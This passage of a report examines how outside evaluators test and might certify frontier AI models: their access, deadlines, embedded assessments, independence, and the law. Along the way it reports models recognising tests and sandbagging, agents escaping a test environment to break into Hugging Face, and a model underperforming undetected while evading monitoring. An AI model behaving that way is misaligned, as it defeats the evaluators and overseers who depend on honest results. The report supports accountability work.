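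| Internal records and staff | Whether the training data included the test, and whether the tested model is the one in use | Anything the company did not record or will not show |

An ability certificate often needs only public access, because one working configuration is enough. An inability certificate that covers determined attackers needs nearly every kind of access in the table, since each rules out another reason a failure might be misleading. Testing even a public product can be risky for outside evaluators, and speakers at the 2024 workshop called for "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for them.

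Evaluators usually get partial access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to its Codex scaffold and answered a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received does not include fine-tuning or training records. METR could therefore read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating, but nothing on the list would let it independently check what happened during training.

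Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks access to outputs is becoming less useful because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them than in real use. It therefore asks for "white-box" access, which includes the network's internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026). For capability claims, the corresponding worry is that a model may recognise a test and sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

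Short deadlines restrict what evaluators can learn as much as limited access does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's work on GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' working conditions that several organisations have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR had hoped to fit careful elicitation into a month, so a model's failure to show an ability after four days of testing is weak evidence that it lacks that ability.

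Certificates could at least show how thorough the audit was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four assurance levels for audits of AI developers, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

Even generous access guarantees little, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behavior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI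 agents, which were often unreliable.

### Evaluators inside the company

That investigation was an *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators work within a developer and have employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

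In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo has the most fully described task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study *subversion*, in which a model tries to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI wants them to assess:

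1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

An assessment built around claims is close to certification. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. But these claims are about what models tend to do and what OpenAI would notice. Like a claim that a model cannot do something, the claim about evaluations is only as strong as the attempts to provoke the behaviour, so Apollo's report would have to state how much effort went into them.

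OpenAI's first assessments all focus on alignment and safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. So the deepest access outsiders have had to an AI developer is not being used to measure what its models can do, although it would help with that. For example, an evaluator who can search the training data can check directly for leaked test questions.

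#### The dispute over Apollo's access

The terms give the assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has approved, unless it involves OpenAI first, and none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise.

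The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the entire scope of the assessment to be part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that this misrepresented the initial access and that talks were continuing. As Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports, Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

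Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If Meinke is right, Apollo could hardly assess the claim about internal use, because records of part of a training run don't show what the models did when employees later used them. Nightingale, another AI safety group, thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

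That result would still be useful if Apollo can publish it with the reasons. Under the agreement, Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR and Redwood had weaker terms when each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary cannot judge how much is missing.

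### Who is independent enough?

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate. They should come from several organisations with different expertise. They should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and the company should not be able to retaliate against them. They should also have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

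Under the letter's definition, an evaluator is independent if the company does not own or govern it, the two have no other significant business together, no payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose in mid-September as its first embedded partner, seems not to meet this standard, because the two also have a business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

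OpenAI's choice of four organisations better fits the condition about different expertise, but the main audience for one of them, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators who take no money from developers can still depend on them in other ways. METR accepts no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some AI companies' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff.

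Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies. Government institutes have less reason to please a developer, but those that work under voluntary agreements can lose their access if the developer withdraws. It seems more realistic to bar large financial conflicts, publish smaller ones and have a second organisation repeat the most important tests.

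### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, which contain 1,120 separate findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

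For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Governments responded to 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19%) and took binding action in only one case.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company that quietly fixes a problem counts as not having responded. OpenAI, for example, told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither has verified this. Even if companies fixed many of these problems privately, the public cannot tell which ones. Food, transport and finance, by contrast, have formal procedures for responding to a finding and verifying the repair,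 according to the study. Its lead researcher, Stephen Casper, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so he is not neutral about outside evaluation.

### What the rules require

Three current texts directly address outside assessment. The European and Illinois wording comes from quotations in Charnock and colleagues, and the White House wording comes from NPR.

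| Text | Status | Operative words | What the outsider assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Applies to developers who sign it | "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | The model, including its capabilities |
| Illinois SB 315, § 10(d) | State law | "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section" | Safety practice |
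| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Safety practice |

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. The Act does not require outside evaluation, as NPR reports, but the code commits its signatories to it, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

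The code is also the only one of these texts that sets a real standard for elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires methods that are at least state of the art and reduce the risk of sandbagging. The elicitation effort must at least match what the relevant malicious users could realistically manage, which is close to the standard OpenAI has adopted for itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

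Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether their safeguards work. The yearly audit checks compliance with the section that contains this duty, so an auditor could in principle report full compliance without testing any model.

**California.** SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks too, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, which would have helped developers defend themselves in court against some claims for damages. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits. Such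 a register is useful but weaker than accreditation, because enrolling does not prove competence.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. They pledged to monitor their own systems' capabilities and to work with an outsider on assessing their safety practices. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments are partly a way to meet this commitment. California sued OpenAI in mid-November, around the time the company announced those assessments. The state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

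None of these texts requires anyone to certify what a model can do. The effect of laws that rely on developers' own frameworks also depends on how much the developers commit to in them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for work with third parties "when available and feasible", so an auditor could hardly show that either company had broken these commitments.

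An audit law can also fail by covering too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks, or do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Is the science ready for certificates?

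Many evaluators say that current methods for testing AI systems are inadequate. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing practices suit agents badly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. A July 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, found that many tests for deceptive behaviour relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer that the field is "in disarray". Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, told NPR that tests become less accurate as they move from a model to a system and then to several agents working together.

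Orallo nevertheless signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, and Reuel is one of Charnock's co-authors. Both want more outside evaluation, which is consistent with thinking that current tests are immature. Developers will release models whether or not the tests are good, and without outsiders they will rely on equally immature tests that nobody else has checked. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US law on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policymaking already provides the authority for rigorous and continuing evaluation. A public agency that buys an AI system could therefore ask for evidence about that system without waiting for a new statute.

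But issuing a certificate is a bigger step than asking for evidence, because people will rely on the certificate without reading the evidence. How much bigger depends on what is being certified. Evaluators can already gather the evidence for an ability certificate on a narrow task, such as the hospital assistant's search for drug recalls. Conduct certificates are also feasible if the certifier gets the logs and the evaluation plan.

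It is premature to certify that the most capable models lack an ability. METR's task suite could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being caught when it was told to evade monitoring. A certifier might still defend a claim of inability about a much weaker model, or a claim that covers only attackers with little money and no access to the model's parameters. The legal protection that SB 813 offered as introduced would be most dangerous for certificates of inability, because a developer with a mistaken certificate would have less reason to keep looking for the ability.

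Accreditation could start before the science is settled, because accredited laboratories already demonstrate their competence by measuring samples whose true values the test organiser knows. They lose credibility if their answers are wrong. For AI evaluators, the samples could be password-locked models, or models like Cedar and Oak from the UK institute's auditing game, mixed with honest ones. The blue team in that game misjudged three of the five models, so most evaluators would probably fail at the first attempt.
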